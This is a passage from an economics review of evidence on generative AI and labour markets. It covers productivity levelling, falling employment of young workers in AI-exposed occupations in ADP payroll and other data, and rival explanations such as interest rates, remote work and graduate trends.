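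Simple arithmetic shows why it might be right. Suppose a task takes h hours by hand, and that instructing the AI and checking its work takes c hours. The result is usable with probability p, and otherwise the worker has to do the task by hand after all. The expected time with AI is

c + (1 − p) × h

so AI saves time only if c is less than p × h. The table takes c as 1.25 hours for everyone.

| | By hand | With AI, p = 0.5 | With AI, p = 0.9 |
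|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 2 hours | 2.25 hours | 1.45 hours |
| Beginner who can spot errors | 6 hours | 4.25 hours | 1.85 hours |
| Beginner who cannot | 6 hours | 1.25 hours, half of it wrong | 1.25 hours, a tenth of it wrong |

The expert loses time with the weaker AI, as METR's programmers did in early 2025, because people who can do a job quickly themselves have little to gain. The expert gains time with the better AI, but the beginner gains more with either one, provided they can recognise a bad result. A beginner who cannot do so appears to work fastest, but someone else has to find the mistakes. Whether AI narrows the gap between beginners and experts depends heavily on who checks the work and whether researchers count that person's time.

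Business advice is a useful test because it is hard to judge. Nicholas Otis and co-authors gave 640 small business owners in Kenya either a standard business guide or a GPT-4 adviser on WhatsApp. On average, the adviser made no difference to their results. Owners who had been doing well did better with it, while those who had been doing badly did worse, apparently because they asked for help with harder problems. All of these owners had the same adviser, so the difference lay in what they asked and what they did with the answers.

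| Study | How a user could judge the output | Who gained most |
|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues, customer support | Read it and see how the customer replied | New and weaker agents |
| Noy and Zhang, short documents | Read it | Weaker writers |
| *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, web server | Run the tests supplied | Less experienced programmers |
| Dell'Acqua and co-authors, product ideas | Read it | Weaker consultants |
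| Dell'Acqua and co-authors, business problem | Compare the figures with the interview notes | Nobody; AI lowered the success rate |
| Otis and co-authors, business advice | Try it and wait | Stronger owners |
| Becker and colleagues, mature software | Review it against strict standards | Nobody; all were experts |

The pattern fits the condition reasonably well, although knowing who gained can influence which tasks we call easy to judge. Only the Kenyan trial shows AI helping people who were already more able on work that is hard to judge. In the other two cases without a gain, AI made people worse or slower. The large company trials of Copilot fit badly, because code in a big product is hard to evaluate and juniors still gained most. Perhaps reviewers caught the juniors' mistakes, in which case some of the work fell on senior colleagues whose time the trials did not count.

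Customer support is also a less clear case than it appears. Alibaba's support staff could easily tell whether a suggested message was polite and relevant, but not whether it would solve the problem, and on average the AI assistant improved ratings but not solutions. A much better test of who benefits more would give beginners and experts the same AI agent and the same hard-to-check work, especially if it counted the time other people spent correcting mistakes.

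The skill that helps people benefit from AI may also have little to do with their field. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan (2026) randomly assigned 179 students, mostly engineers, to spend three days teaching themselves how language models work using either only ChatGPT or only other resources. The ChatGPT group did better on a test on average, but neither grades nor prior knowledge predicted who gained. The students who gained were good at questioning the model and checking its answers, and some of the others did worse than they would have without it. However, students rated this ability themselves, and people who use language models well may find it easier to learn about them. If the result holds elsewhere, a beginner who is skilled with AI could gain more from it than an expert who is not.

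### Opening expert work to more people

Autor takes the levelling results as a sign that AI could reverse some of the damage computers did to middle-paid work. In a 2024 essay summarised by Quartz, he argues that computers made information easy to get, which favoured the minority trained to make decisions with it. He thinks AI can also support the decision itself. With suitable training, people without a professional degree could then take on some of the work now reserved for doctors, lawyers and software engineers. He writes that AI, used well, could help in "restoring the middle-skill, middle-class heart of the US labor market".

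Autor's proposal goes further than the customer support results, which show AI helping new agents match experienced ones in the same job but don't show it preparing them for another profession, such as law. Someone drafting a contract with AI needs to recognise a dangerous clause, and that kind of checking seems to reward expertise. The training Autor insists on is therefore essential, and his proposal is most realistic for people who already have a foundation in the field, such as nurses who take on some diagnosis.

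If the plan succeeds, it should also lower the pay of the people already doing the work. In Autor and Thompson's model, when a machine takes over a job's hardest tasks, more people can do the job, employment rises and pay falls. Autor partly welcomes this because he hopes AI will weaken the monopoly power of doctors and lawyers and make their services cheaper.

The supply and demand equations from the opening section show how the gains and losses divide up. If demand stays put and AI increases the supply of qualified workers by ΔS, then

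Δw = −ΔS / (η + ε)

Suppose supply increases by 30 log points and ε is 1. If η, the response of employment to pay, is 2, pay falls by 10 log points and employment rises by 20, so total earnings in the occupation rise. Existing members lose about a tenth of their pay, while newcomers gain if they earned less elsewhere. If η is only 0.5, pay falls by 20 log points and employment rises by 10, so total earnings fall. Autor's hope is therefore most likely to be realised in services that people would buy much more of if they were cheaper. Health care and legal advice may qualify, since many people now go without them.

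Freelance markets give an early indication of what happens to pay, because clients can change what they buy from one job to the next. Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou compared freelancers on Upwork before and after the release of ChatGPT. In the most affected occupations, such as writing and editing, each freelancer's monthly jobs fell by about 2% and monthly earnings by about 5%, relative to less affected occupations. Because both the number of jobs and the pay per job fell, demand for these freelancers must have fallen, so extra competition from newcomers cannot be the whole explanation. Freelancers with a record of good work were not protected, and the most highly regarded may even have lost more. Levelling would have this effect if clients could get adequate writing from ChatGPT or from a cheaper writer who used it.

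## What has happened to the hiring of young workers in jobs exposed to AI

In the US, the number of people in their early twenties working in the most AI-exposed occupations has fallen since late 2022, while the number of older workers in those occupations has kept pace with employment in other occupations. Employers might have been expected to want more beginners if AI raises beginners' output the most. Economists who think AI caused the fall call it seniority-biased technological change, which lowers demand for junior workers relative to senior ones in the same field. The race model would not capture such a change, because a trainee accountant and a senior one usually both have degrees.

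### The payroll records

The best-known evidence comes from ADP, the largest American payroll company, whose clients employ over 26 million people. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) follow the firms that appear in ADP's records every month from January 2021 to June 2026, which have between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees in any month. The economists first published their results in August 2025 and revised them a year later. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab updates the main series monthly on its *Canaries Dashboard*.

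Payroll records are more reliable than surveys or online CVs, but the sample is not nationally representative. It has too many manufacturers and wholesalers, too few shops and restaurants, and hardly any firms with fewer than ten employees. It also has a larger share of AI-exposed jobs than the national workforce. Because it includes only firms that survived the whole period, its employment grew by 6.3% between November 2022 and June 2026, about twice the national rate.

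ADP also lacks a job title for about 30% of workers. The economists fill the gaps, where they can, with the same person's title from another month. Among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed fifth of occupations, employment fell by 12% with the filled-in titles and by 8% without them.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues rank occupations by the 2023 exposure scores, counting tasks that need extra software as half, and divide them into fifths. The top fifth includes computer programmers, paralegals and bookkeepers, and the bottom fifth includes cleaners and plumbers. Across all ages, employment grew by about 6% from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to June 2026, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth. The economists conclude that AI has not caused widespread job losses.

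The picture for workers aged 22 to 25 is quite different.

| Occupations | Share of the age group's jobs in November 2022 | Change in employment by June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two most exposed fifths | 57% | −11% |
| Three least exposed fifths | 43% | +10% |
| All | 100% | −2% |

Older workers show no comparable gap. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed fifths grew by about 10%.

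### Where the 19% comes from

The main estimate in the August 2026 revision is that employment of young workers in exposed occupations is 19% lower than it would be if it had kept pace with that of young workers in less exposed occupations. For every 100 young workers in exposed occupations in November 2022, there were 89 in June 2026. There would have been 110 if their number had grown as fast as in less exposed occupations, and 89 is 19% below 110. The number of young workers in exposed occupations therefore fell by 11%, not 19%, and the rest of the gap is due to growth in less exposed occupations.

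The first version, from August 2025, reported a 13% relative decline, and the second, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), reported 16%. Those figures came from a regression that compared exposed and less exposed jobs within the same firm in the same month, so a firm-wide hiring freeze would not have counted as an effect of exposure. The 19% figure is not adjusted in this way. By the new measure, the shortfall was already 15% in July 2025, so it has since widened by four percentage points, not the six suggested by comparing 19% with the original 13%.

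The within-firm estimates have since become less certain. The economists improved how they match ADP's job titles to exposure scores and began filling in missing titles. When they apply the original filters to the new data, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of jobs falls by 5.3 log points relative to the least exposed fifth, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The August 2025 version reported a fall of 11.7 log points. For the second most exposed fifth, the estimated fall is now 12.8 log points, compared with 10.5 originally.

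Anyone can check the simple measure with a calculator, but part of the 19% may reflect which firms were growing, an effect the within-firm regression was designed to remove. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), their summary of the revision, the economists accept that this sensitivity raises "legitimate questions" about how much of the pattern AI caused. The gap also shrinks when they account for education, and it is much smaller in national survey data.

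Employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell in every region of the United States, by about 21% in the West, 13% in the Northeast, 9% in the Midwest and 7% in the South. In the states where people use Anthropic's Claude most relative to the size of the labour force, it fell by about 19%. Young women's employment fell more steeply than young men's, which is consistent with more women working in exposed occupations.

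### Fewer hires, with little change in pay

Employment in a group can fall because firms hire fewer people or because more people leave. Brynjolfsson and colleagues count a hire when a worker first appears on a firm's payroll and a separation when a worker disappears from it. They divide the twelve-month total of each by the number of workers a year earlier.

Hiring and separation rates have both fallen since 2022 for workers of all ages. Among young workers, the separation rate, which covers both quitting and losing a job, fell at least as much in the most exposed jobs as in the least exposed. The employment gap between these jobs opened because firms cut hiring more in the exposed ones. A hiring slowdown quickly reduces the number of workers aged 22 to 25, because roughly a quarter of them turn 26 each year even if nobody resigns.

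Danish data show a similar pattern. Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026), in *AI Adoption and Firm Size*, linked a government survey of firms' technology use to a register of every wage payment. By late 2025, employment at firms that had adopted AI in 2023 was 11% further below its earlier trend than at other firms, because of reduced hiring, not layoffs. The shortfall was 25% in exposed occupations and 7% in others. All of the effect came from firms with fewer than 100 full-time staff, which the ADP sample underrepresents. The study covers workers of all ages, so it supports the finding about hiring but not the finding about young workers.

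A fall in demand should also push pay down. In the ADP data, trends in real base pay differ little by age or exposure. Because averages also reflect changes in who is employed, the economists looked separately at people who stayed with the same firm and at new recruits. Pay grew slightly more slowly in exposed jobs for stayers of all ages, not just the young. Starting pay for young recruits had no clear relationship with exposure. Base pay leaves out bonuses, commission and shares, which make up a large part of earnings in some of the most exposed jobs.

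Because pay stayed flat, Δw is zero in the supply and demand equations from the opening section, and the change in demand equals the change in employment. Demand for young workers in exposed jobs therefore fell by about 21 log points relative to other jobs. Pay may have stayed flat because starting pay is slow to fall. When pay is stuck, employers decide how many people work, and the supply equation no longer holds. This is more plausible than what the equations imply if they do hold, which is that young people lost interest in these careers just as demand fell, and by the same amount. The other possibility, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues take from Autor and Thompson, is that AI removed easy tasks from some jobs and hard tasks from others, with opposite effects on pay.

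*AI Is Already Eroding Wages* (Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, 2025) does find a fall in starting pay. It uses online career profiles of 138 million American workers and groups firms by how exposed their October 2022 jobs were to AI. After ChatGPT's release, starting pay for new junior positions fell by 6.3% in the more exposed four fifths of firms relative to the least exposed fifth. It fell by 5.9% for mid-level positions and held steady or rose for senior ones. The fall was larger at more exposed firms, reaching 7.7% across all new positions in the most exposed fifth.

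However, some of those wages are estimates. The data provider has about 200 million salary observations from job advertisements, visa paperwork and workers' own reports, and it predicts the rest with a statistical model. The model uses a worker's job and career history, so it can miss a raise or cut that an employer gives to everyone in a role. The study also found that new junior recruits at exposed firms had less education than before, so wages may have fallen partly because firms hired different kinds of workers. It found similar declines in official wage data, but that data covers whole industries and does not separate juniors from seniors.

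The payroll figures are better evidence on what young recruits earn, because they record actual salaries. Consistent with these figures, Bonin and colleagues found no response in pay in the Danish wage register. So far, fewer young people are getting these jobs, but those who do seem to earn about what they would have earned anyway.

### Automation, complementary use and codified knowledge

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used data from Anthropic's Economic Index to measure how much people use Claude in each occupation, how much of that use is automation and how much is complementary. They then related all three measures at once to employment growth from November 2022 to June 2026. The table gives the change in employment for an increase of one standard deviation in each kind of use.

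| Age | Automation | Complementary use |
|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −9.8% | +1.6% |
| 26–30 | −3.6% | +1.0% |
| 31–34 | −1.7% | +1.4% |
| 35–40 | −1.4% | +0.4% |
| 41–49 | −0.8% | +2.4% |
| 50 and over | −0.6% | +1.5% |

Automation is associated with lower employment among young workers. The association weakens steadily with age and is statistically significant only for the two youngest groups. Complementary use is associated with higher employment only among workers over 40, as the estimates for other age groups are not clearly different from zero. Newer usage data give a similar result for automation, at −8.4% for the youngest workers, but the estimate for complementary use becomes slightly negative.

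The economists consider this age pattern their most direct evidence of how AI affects employment. It would be surprising if interest rates or remote work had hit young people hardest in exactly the occupations where Claude's users delegate whole tasks. But the usage data date from 2025 and 2026, well after the gap began to open. Firms that had already stopped hiring juniors might have given Claude more work for that reason, so part of the causation could run the other way.

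One explanation for why AI would replace young workers in particular is that graduates arrive with codified knowledge from courses and textbooks, which language models have also learned, while experienced workers have tacit knowledge, which the models lack. To test this, the economists had a language model rate 7,514 job titles from 1 to 10 for their reliance on each kind of knowledge. Young workers' employment grew more slowly in occupations that rely heavily on codified knowledge, and older workers' employment grew faster in those that rely heavily on tacit knowledge.

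The first half of this test is weak. The instructions to the model defined codified knowledge largely as what formal education teaches, so the rating is close to a measure of schooling. Once the economists account for the share of graduates in each occupation, the result for codified knowledge is no longer statistically significant. The test therefore can't distinguish the effect of AI replacing book learning from the effects of anything else that has hurt graduates' job prospects since 2022. The result for tacit knowledge among experienced workers remains significant after the same adjustment.

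### Firms that advertise for AI integrators

The payroll study compares occupations and does not identify which employers use AI. *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) does, using data that the company Revelio Labs collects from LinkedIn profiles and job advertisements. The data cover about 65 million workers at 281,111 American firms. Revelio assigns each position one of seven seniority levels based on the job, the person's career so far and their age, and the study counts the two lowest levels as junior. The figures below come from the May 2026 version of the study.

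A firm counts as an adopter if it has advertised for a "GenAI integrator", someone to build generative AI into the firm's own work. The economists searched 198.8 million advertisements for terms such as "ChatGPT" and "LLM" and found 603,152 matches. They then used a language model, which classified 131,845 of these as advertisements for integrators rather than ones that only mention AI. By March 2025, 10,433 firms, or 3.7% of the sample, had advertised for an integrator.

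As a check, the economists looked at how employees describe their jobs on LinkedIn. By late 2024, the share of descriptions mentioning generative AI had risen by 3.5 percentage points at adopters and by 0.7 points at other firms. The method counts firms as non-adopters if their staff use ChatGPT without an official project, so the comparison group includes some AI users. This probably makes the measured effect too small.

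From 2015 to 2022, junior employment moved in parallel at firms that adopted AI and at other firms. The two trends began to diverge in the first quarter of 2023, and after six quarters junior employment at adopters was about 9% lower relative to other firms. Senior employment had been growing faster at adopters since 2015 and continued to do so.

Adopters are unusual firms, with 546 employees on average against 108 elsewhere, and about half are in information or professional services. To account for this, Hosseini and Lichtinger also compared juniors with seniors inside the same firm, which removes anything that affects the whole firm equally, and allowed for trends that affect juniors across an industry. The relative fall was again about 9%. Junior employment began to fall about two quarters after a firm's first integrator advertisement and was 8% lower after eight quarters. Between late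 2022 and early 2025, junior employment at adopters fell by about 7 log points in the most exposed 25% of jobs relative to the least exposed 25%, while senior employment in the most exposed jobs kept rising relative to the least exposed.

Slower hiring was the main cause here too. After 2022, adopters hired 4.0 fewer juniors per quarter than they would have if they had followed the trend at other firms, and 1.1 fewer juniors left. Hosseini and Lichtinger describe the drop in hiring as about 80%, but this is relative to the average firm in the sample, which hired 5.06 juniors per quarter. Adopters are much larger and hired about 30 people per quarter, roughly half of them juniors, so the drop was closer to 25% of their own junior hiring.

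### How AI can help juniors most and still reduce demand for them

Experiments such as the one in customer support compare people doing the same task with and without AI. But an employer can also stop giving the task to a person. Hosseini and Lichtinger adapt the task models of Acemoglu, Autor and Restrepo to include both possibilities.

In their version, juniors do a firm's simpler tasks and seniors the harder ones. AI takes over the simplest tasks completely and makes people faster at the rest, with at least as large a gain for juniors as for seniors. The firm's output and everyone's pay stay fixed. The change in demand for juniors then has three parts:

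- **Displacement.** Juniors lose the tasks that AI does alone.
- **Productivity.** Juniors get through their remaining tasks faster, so the same amount of work may need fewer of them.
- **Reallocation.** Because AI helps juniors more, they become the cheaper choice for some tasks that seniors used to do.

The first part always reduces demand for juniors and the third never does. The sign of the second depends on how easily the firm can use more of one task in place of another. Call this elasticity σ (here it applies to tasks, whereas in the race model it applied to groups of workers). If AI makes juniors a fraction δ more productive, then the labour needed for each remaining junior task changes by the factor

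(P after / P before)^σ × (1 + δ)^(σ − 1)

where P is the cost of a unit of the firm's output, which AI lowers. If σ is 1 or less, the factor is below 1 and the firm needs fewer juniors per task. If σ is well above 1, the firm may use so much more of the work juniors do that it needs more of them.

Suppose an accounting firm has ten juniors and ten seniors. Every audit needs the same mix of tasks, so σ is zero and the factor is 1/(1 + δ). AI takes over work that occupied four juniors, such as typing in figures from receipts. It makes juniors 50% faster at everything else and seniors 10% faster. Seniors earn 40% more than juniors. Before AI, some work, such as drafting routine letters to clients, took either one senior or 1.5 juniors, so it was cheaper to give it to a senior. With AI, one junior can do it, which costs less than using a senior.

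| Step | Juniors needed | Seniors needed |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 10 | 10 |
| After displacement | 6 | 10 |
| After productivity gains | 4 | 9.1 |
| After reallocation | 5 | 8.2 |

The gain in speed from AI was five times as large for junior workers as for senior workers, which is part of the reason the firm needs half as many juniors.

The example assumes that output stays the same, but a firm with lower costs may win more work. If the number of audits rose by 30%, the firm would need 6.5 juniors and 10.6 seniors. This would resemble the American data, in which senior employment keeps growing at firms where junior employment falls. The firm would have to double its output to keep all ten juniors.

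Hosseini and Lichtinger looked for displacement and reallocation in 355,013 job advertisements from 1,000 firms, using a language model to match each advertisement to tasks on the O*NET list. They compared the period before 2023 with the period after. At firms that adopted AI, exposed tasks disappeared from junior advertisements faster than at other firms. The difference was about 4 percentage points for each standard deviation of exposure, or 15 to 17 points between the least and most exposed tasks. They found no such pattern in senior advertisements.

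Displacement would produce this result, but the evidence is weak. The 4-point estimate has a standard error of about 2, so it is only marginally significant. An employer might also stop mentioning a task because everyone can now do it in a few minutes with AI, even if juniors still do it.

Usage data from Anthropic give some independent support. In occupations staffed mostly by junior workers, users handed work over to Claude in 52% of the conversations that the researchers could classify, compared with 40% in occupations staffed mostly by senior workers.

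Tasks that had mostly appeared in senior job advertisements showed no sign of moving into junior ones. In the accounting firm, that would leave four juniors instead of five, because the one change in their favour would be missing. Autor's hope that AI will let less experienced people take on expert work depends on a similar shift, which had not appeared in these advertisements by early 2025.

### Cutting in anticipation

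Junior employment at adopting firms began to fall within months of ChatGPT's release. Firms rarely reorganise their work that fast, and the models of early 2023 could do much less than today's. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that many firms were reacting to what they expected AI to do.

Their reasoning starts from the cost of dismissing people. If a firm expects to keep a recruit, it hires when the person's work is worth at least pay plus the cost of recruitment. If it expects to dismiss the recruit next year, it should also count the cost of doing so:

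value of the work ≥ pay + recruitment cost + d × dismissal cost

where d, slightly below 1, discounts a cost that comes a year later. Suppose a junior earns $50,000, recruitment costs $5,000, dismissal would cost $10,000 and d is 0.95. The work then has to be worth $64,500 instead of $55,000. Some juniors whose work is worth hiring for today will not get the job, even if AI cannot yet do any of it.

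This explanation fits the evidence that firms cut hiring but did not dismiss more people. It also fits what companies were saying at the time. Mentions of AI in their calls with investors tripled between late 2022 and mid-2023, and several well-known firms publicly linked changes in hiring to AI. But the data cannot test the idea directly. Hiring would also have fallen early if something other than AI had started the decline, and *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no significant rise in graduates' unemployment even in summer 2026.

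If firms cut junior hiring in anticipation of AI, hiring could recover where they overestimated what AI would do. No such recovery had appeared by June 2026, when the payroll gap was still widening more than three years after the cuts began. Firms that expected to use AI but never advertised for someone to integrate it may also have hired fewer juniors. These firms would count as non-adopters, so comparing adopters with non-adopters would miss their cuts.

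## How much of the change in entry-level hiring is due to AI

Few economists dispute that American employers have slowed hiring of young people in the occupations most exposed to AI, but they disagree about the cause. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, eight months after the Federal Reserve began its fastest series of interest rate rises in forty years, and when many office staff had recently switched to working from home. All three changes mainly affected people who work at computers, so any of them could have opened a hiring gap between more and less exposed jobs.

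Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several rival explanations on their payroll data by comparing only occupations that are similar in some respect. Their sample was workers aged 22 to 25 at firms that appear in ADP's records from January 2018. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment grew 17.9 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. (The 19% in the previous section compares the top two fifths with the bottom three.) The table shows the gap after each adjustment.

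| Adjustment for differences in | Gap, percentage points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 | 3.6 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | 4.1 |
| Whether people can do the job from home | −17.3 | 4.0 |
| Share of job advertisements offering remote work | −15.2 | 4.6 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 | 5.3 |
| Interest rates, remote work advertisements and degrees together | −8.0 | 5.7 |

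On these figures, AI could account for nearly all of the gap or for less than half of it. After the last adjustment, the margin of error includes an effect of zero.

### Interest rates

Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) argue in *Looking for the Ladder* that interest rates explain the fall in hiring. Both are economists at Google, which has a commercial interest in AI's reputation, but others can check their data. They counted 238 million online job advertisements and found that vacancies in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022, before ChatGPT existed and just as rates began to rise, then fell sharply for the rest of that year. OpenAI let other companies build on ChatGPT only in March 2023, and launched a version with data protection for businesses that August. In late 2023, fewer than 10% of large firms in a Census Bureau survey planned to use AI in production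 in the next six months.

Higher interest rates should affect workers of all ages, so Iscenko and Curto Millet also had to explain why employment fell most among the young. They argue that when recruitment slows, workers still age out of the youngest group and into the older ones, but fewer recruits replace them. Suppose everyone enters an occupation at 22, and firms permanently cut recruitment by a fifth. Each year a full-sized cohort turns 26 and a smaller one replaces it, so the number of workers aged 22 to 25 falls by 5% of its original size. After 43 months, the time from ChatGPT's release to June 2026, it is about 18% lower, while the number of older workers has barely changed.

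Any lasting cut in hiring in exposed occupations, whatever the cause, would therefore produce roughly the age pattern in the payroll data. Iscenko and Curto Millet also found that advertisements for junior and senior positions in exposed occupations fell more or less in parallel from their 2022 peak, as we would expect in a general slowdown.

An equal hiring slowdown across all occupations might still reduce young workers' employment more in AI-exposed jobs, because graduates tend to start work at 22 or later, while many cooks and cleaners start at 18. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar gap between more and less exposed jobs among workers aged 18 to 21 and in occupations with few graduates, where starting ages differ little. Hiring must therefore have slowed more in exposed jobs, but this does not show whether interest rates were the reason.

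Iscenko and Curto Millet point out that 38% of workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations are in information, finance, or professional and technical services, compared with under 2% in the least exposed fifth. They consider these industries especially sensitive to the cost of capital. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen replied in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026) with earlier estimates of how employment in each occupation responds to rate changes. In those estimates, AI-exposed occupations are less sensitive on average, partly because construction is very sensitive and hardly exposed. But the estimates predate 2020, mostly reflect goods-producing industries, and do not distinguish young workers from old. They are a poor guide to how the 2022 rate rises affected junior hiring in software or finance, so the tiny change in the second row of the table is weaker evidence than it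 looks.

A Census Bureau working paper, *You're (not) Hired* (2026) by Lee Tucker, provides a better test. Tucker used official records that link workers to employers to compare industries within states by their exposure to AI. Employment of people aged 22 to 24 in the most exposed fifth fell by 12% over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, mainly because hiring dropped. Highly exposed industries were not unusually sensitive to surprise changes in monetary policy. Tucker estimated that the surprises up to 2023 explained at most a quarter of the young workers' relative decline by mid-2025, or about 3 of the 12 points. The gap in the payroll data also kept widening after interest rates stopped rising and began to fall.

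Timing remains a problem for the AI explanation. When the Stanford team controlled for everything that affected a whole firm at once, the decline in exposed jobs became statistically significant only in 2024. The team accepts that other factors probably caused at least part of the earlier fall. That result comes from the November 2025 estimates, which have since become less certain. Tucker, however, found that hiring fell immediately after ChatGPT's release, too early for the software to have been doing the work. Firms may have cut back in anticipation, or something else may have changed at about the same time.

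The effects of interest rates and AI are easier to separate in Sweden, because its central bank first raised rates in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT. *Same Storm, Different Boats* (Lodefalk, Löthman and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4.6 million job advertisements on the country's largest recruitment site. After the rate rise, advertisements in the quarter of occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 12% relative to others. The additional fall after ChatGPT was about 6% and not statistically significant (p = 0.11). This split depends partly on the exposure measure. With the American scores from 2023, more of the fall came after ChatGPT.

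In Swedish employment registers, however, the same economists found that by early 2025, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in highly exposed occupations had fallen by 5.5% relative to less exposed occupations at the same employers, while employment of those over 50 had risen by 1.3%. They interpret this to mean that employers advertised similar numbers of vacancies but filled fewer of them with juniors. Exposed and unexposed jobs had not followed exactly the same trend before ChatGPT either, so the result needs some caution. Lodefalk and colleagues report that researchers who used the same method in Finland found no effect on the young.

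### Remote work

Lambert and Schindler (2026) argue in *The Broken Ladder* that many studies have mistaken the effect of remote work for the effect of AI. They used 243 million records of new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the US, the UK, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. Occupations that rank high for AI exposure also tend to rank high for remote work, with a rank correlation of 0.77. Software developers and management consultants are near the top of both rankings, and electricians and janitors are near the bottom.

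Remote work could put employers off juniors because juniors need supervision and learn by being near colleagues. In one study that Lambert and Schindler cite, engineers who sat near their teammates got 18.3% more feedback on their work. The two economists put this into a model of what a junior is worth to a firm:

value of a junior = (annual surplus + λ × value of a senior) / (r + λ + δ)

The annual surplus is the junior's output minus pay and the cost of senior colleagues' time. λ is the yearly rate at which juniors become seniors, r is the discount rate and δ is the yearly rate at which juniors leave. If the surplus is $4,000, a senior is worth $40,000 to the firm, λ is 0.25, r is 0.05 and δ is 0.2, the junior is worth ($4,000 + 0.25 × $40,000) / (0.25 + 0.05 + 0.2), or $28,000. If remote work slows learning so that λ falls to 0.15, the value drops to $25,000. If supervision also takes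 $3,000 more of senior time a year, the value drops to $17,500, and the firm would hire fewer juniors without having bought any AI.

To separate the two influences, Lambert and Schindler related the junior share of new hires to each kind of exposure alone, then to both together. The figures are for a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure, comparing occupations within states.

| | Change in junior share of hires, entered alone | Entered together |
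|---|---|---|
| AI exposure | −1.34 points | −0.41 points |
| Remote work exposure | −1.69 points | −1.42 points |

Comparisons within firms gave similar results. Firms that had advertised remote jobs in 2021 and 2022 also reduced their junior share of hires afterwards, compared with firms whose jobs were similarly exposed to AI and remote work.

This result doesn't appear in the payroll data, where adjusting for remote work barely narrows the gap, as the first table showed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also followed Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could, and AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of new hires. The disagreement may be partly due to different definitions of a junior. The payroll study uses age, while Lambert and Schindler use Revelio's seniority labels, as Hosseini and Lichtinger did.

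The remote work explanation fits least well with the evidence from jobs that have to be done on site. Bank tellers, receptionists and file clerks have fairly high AI exposure but mostly cannot work from home, and among jobs of this kind too, young people's employment grew more slowly where exposure was higher. In Sweden, advertisements for exposed jobs that cannot be done remotely fell by about 21% after ChatGPT's release, while the fall for those that can was close to zero.

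Entering two closely related measures into one regression also creates a problem. Lambert and Schindler measured remote work from what employers offered in job advertisements, whereas the AI scores record what raters in 2023 thought a language model could do. If both partly measure how much of a job is done on a computer, the regression will attribute most of the effect to the more accurate one. Lambert and Schindler simulated this and found that random errors in the AI scores were very unlikely to explain their result. But the errors in exposure scores are not random, because raters misjudge similar jobs in similar ways.

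Remote work and AI adoption may also be linked. *Organizational Technology Ladders* (2026) finds that firms with more remote jobs in 2021 and 2022 were more likely to mention generative AI in their later recruitment. Some of the apparent effect of remote work could therefore have come through AI, and Lambert and Schindler had no comparable data on which firms had adopted AI. They say their findings concern only the relative hiring of juniors and seniors up to 2025, and do not rule out strong effects of AI on the labour market. Remote work has probably made juniors less attractive to hire, but it is a poor explanation for why young bank tellers and receptionists are losing ground.

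### Graduates

Adjusting for education is the only adjustment that substantially reduces the payroll estimate. Controlling for each occupation's share of graduates reduces the gap from 17.9 points to 9.1. In a second sample, of firms followed since 2021, the same control reduces it from 19.3 points to 5.9, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Young graduates may have struggled in the job market for reasons unrelated to AI. Many were at school or university during the pandemic and may have learned less, and demand for graduates was already weakening before 2022, as earlier sections described. Because AI-exposed occupations employ many graduates, a study that ignored education would attribute their difficulties to AI.

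The other interpretation is that AI reduces demand especially for educated workers, because language models have learned the codified knowledge that graduates bring. Adjusting for education would then remove part of the effect that the researchers are trying to measure. An invented example shows why the data alone can't tell us which interpretation is right. Suppose employment among young workers changed as follows.

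| | Rated highly exposed | Rated little exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate occupations | −20% | −12% |
| Other occupations | −8% | 0% |

If three quarters of the highly exposed jobs and one quarter of the little exposed ones are in graduate occupations, the average changes in entry-level hiring are −17% and −3%, a gap of 14 points. Comparing graduate jobs only with graduate jobs, and non-graduate jobs only with non-graduate jobs, gives a gap of 8 points. Perhaps something other than AI reduced hiring in every graduate occupation by 12%, and AI reduced it by another 8 points in the highly exposed ones. Or perhaps AI caused the whole fall, because it can also do much of the work in graduate jobs that raters scored as little exposed. In that case, even the 14-point gap understates AI's effect.

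Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the estimates with and without the adjustment as the two ends of a range. In occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have degrees, they found that young employment fell in the most exposed jobs and grew in the least exposed, with a visible gap up to age 30. A slump confined to graduates would not explain this. In occupations where more than 70% have degrees, however, employment fell overall and differed little by exposure. That suggests either that something reduced graduate employment regardless of exposure, or that the exposure scores rank professional jobs poorly. This second group also includes no occupations from the least exposed fifth, where graduates never make up more than 35% of workers.

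### The pandemic boom and its end

Employment in the occupations most exposed to AI was already changing unusually before ChatGPT. During the pandemic, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth, compared with 2018 and 2019. This relative employment peaked around mid-2020, when many on-site jobs had disappeared, and has fallen by about 30 points since. The decline could be the end of a boom, especially in technology, where firms hired more people than they later wanted.

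Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the boom had fully unwound by November 2022, when the relative position of exposed jobs had returned to its 2018 and 2019 level. If hiring were only returning to normal, the decline should have stopped there, but the relative position of these jobs fell another 17 points. The decline is also not confined to technology, since leaving out computer occupations hardly changes the estimate and leaving out technology firms reduces it only slightly.

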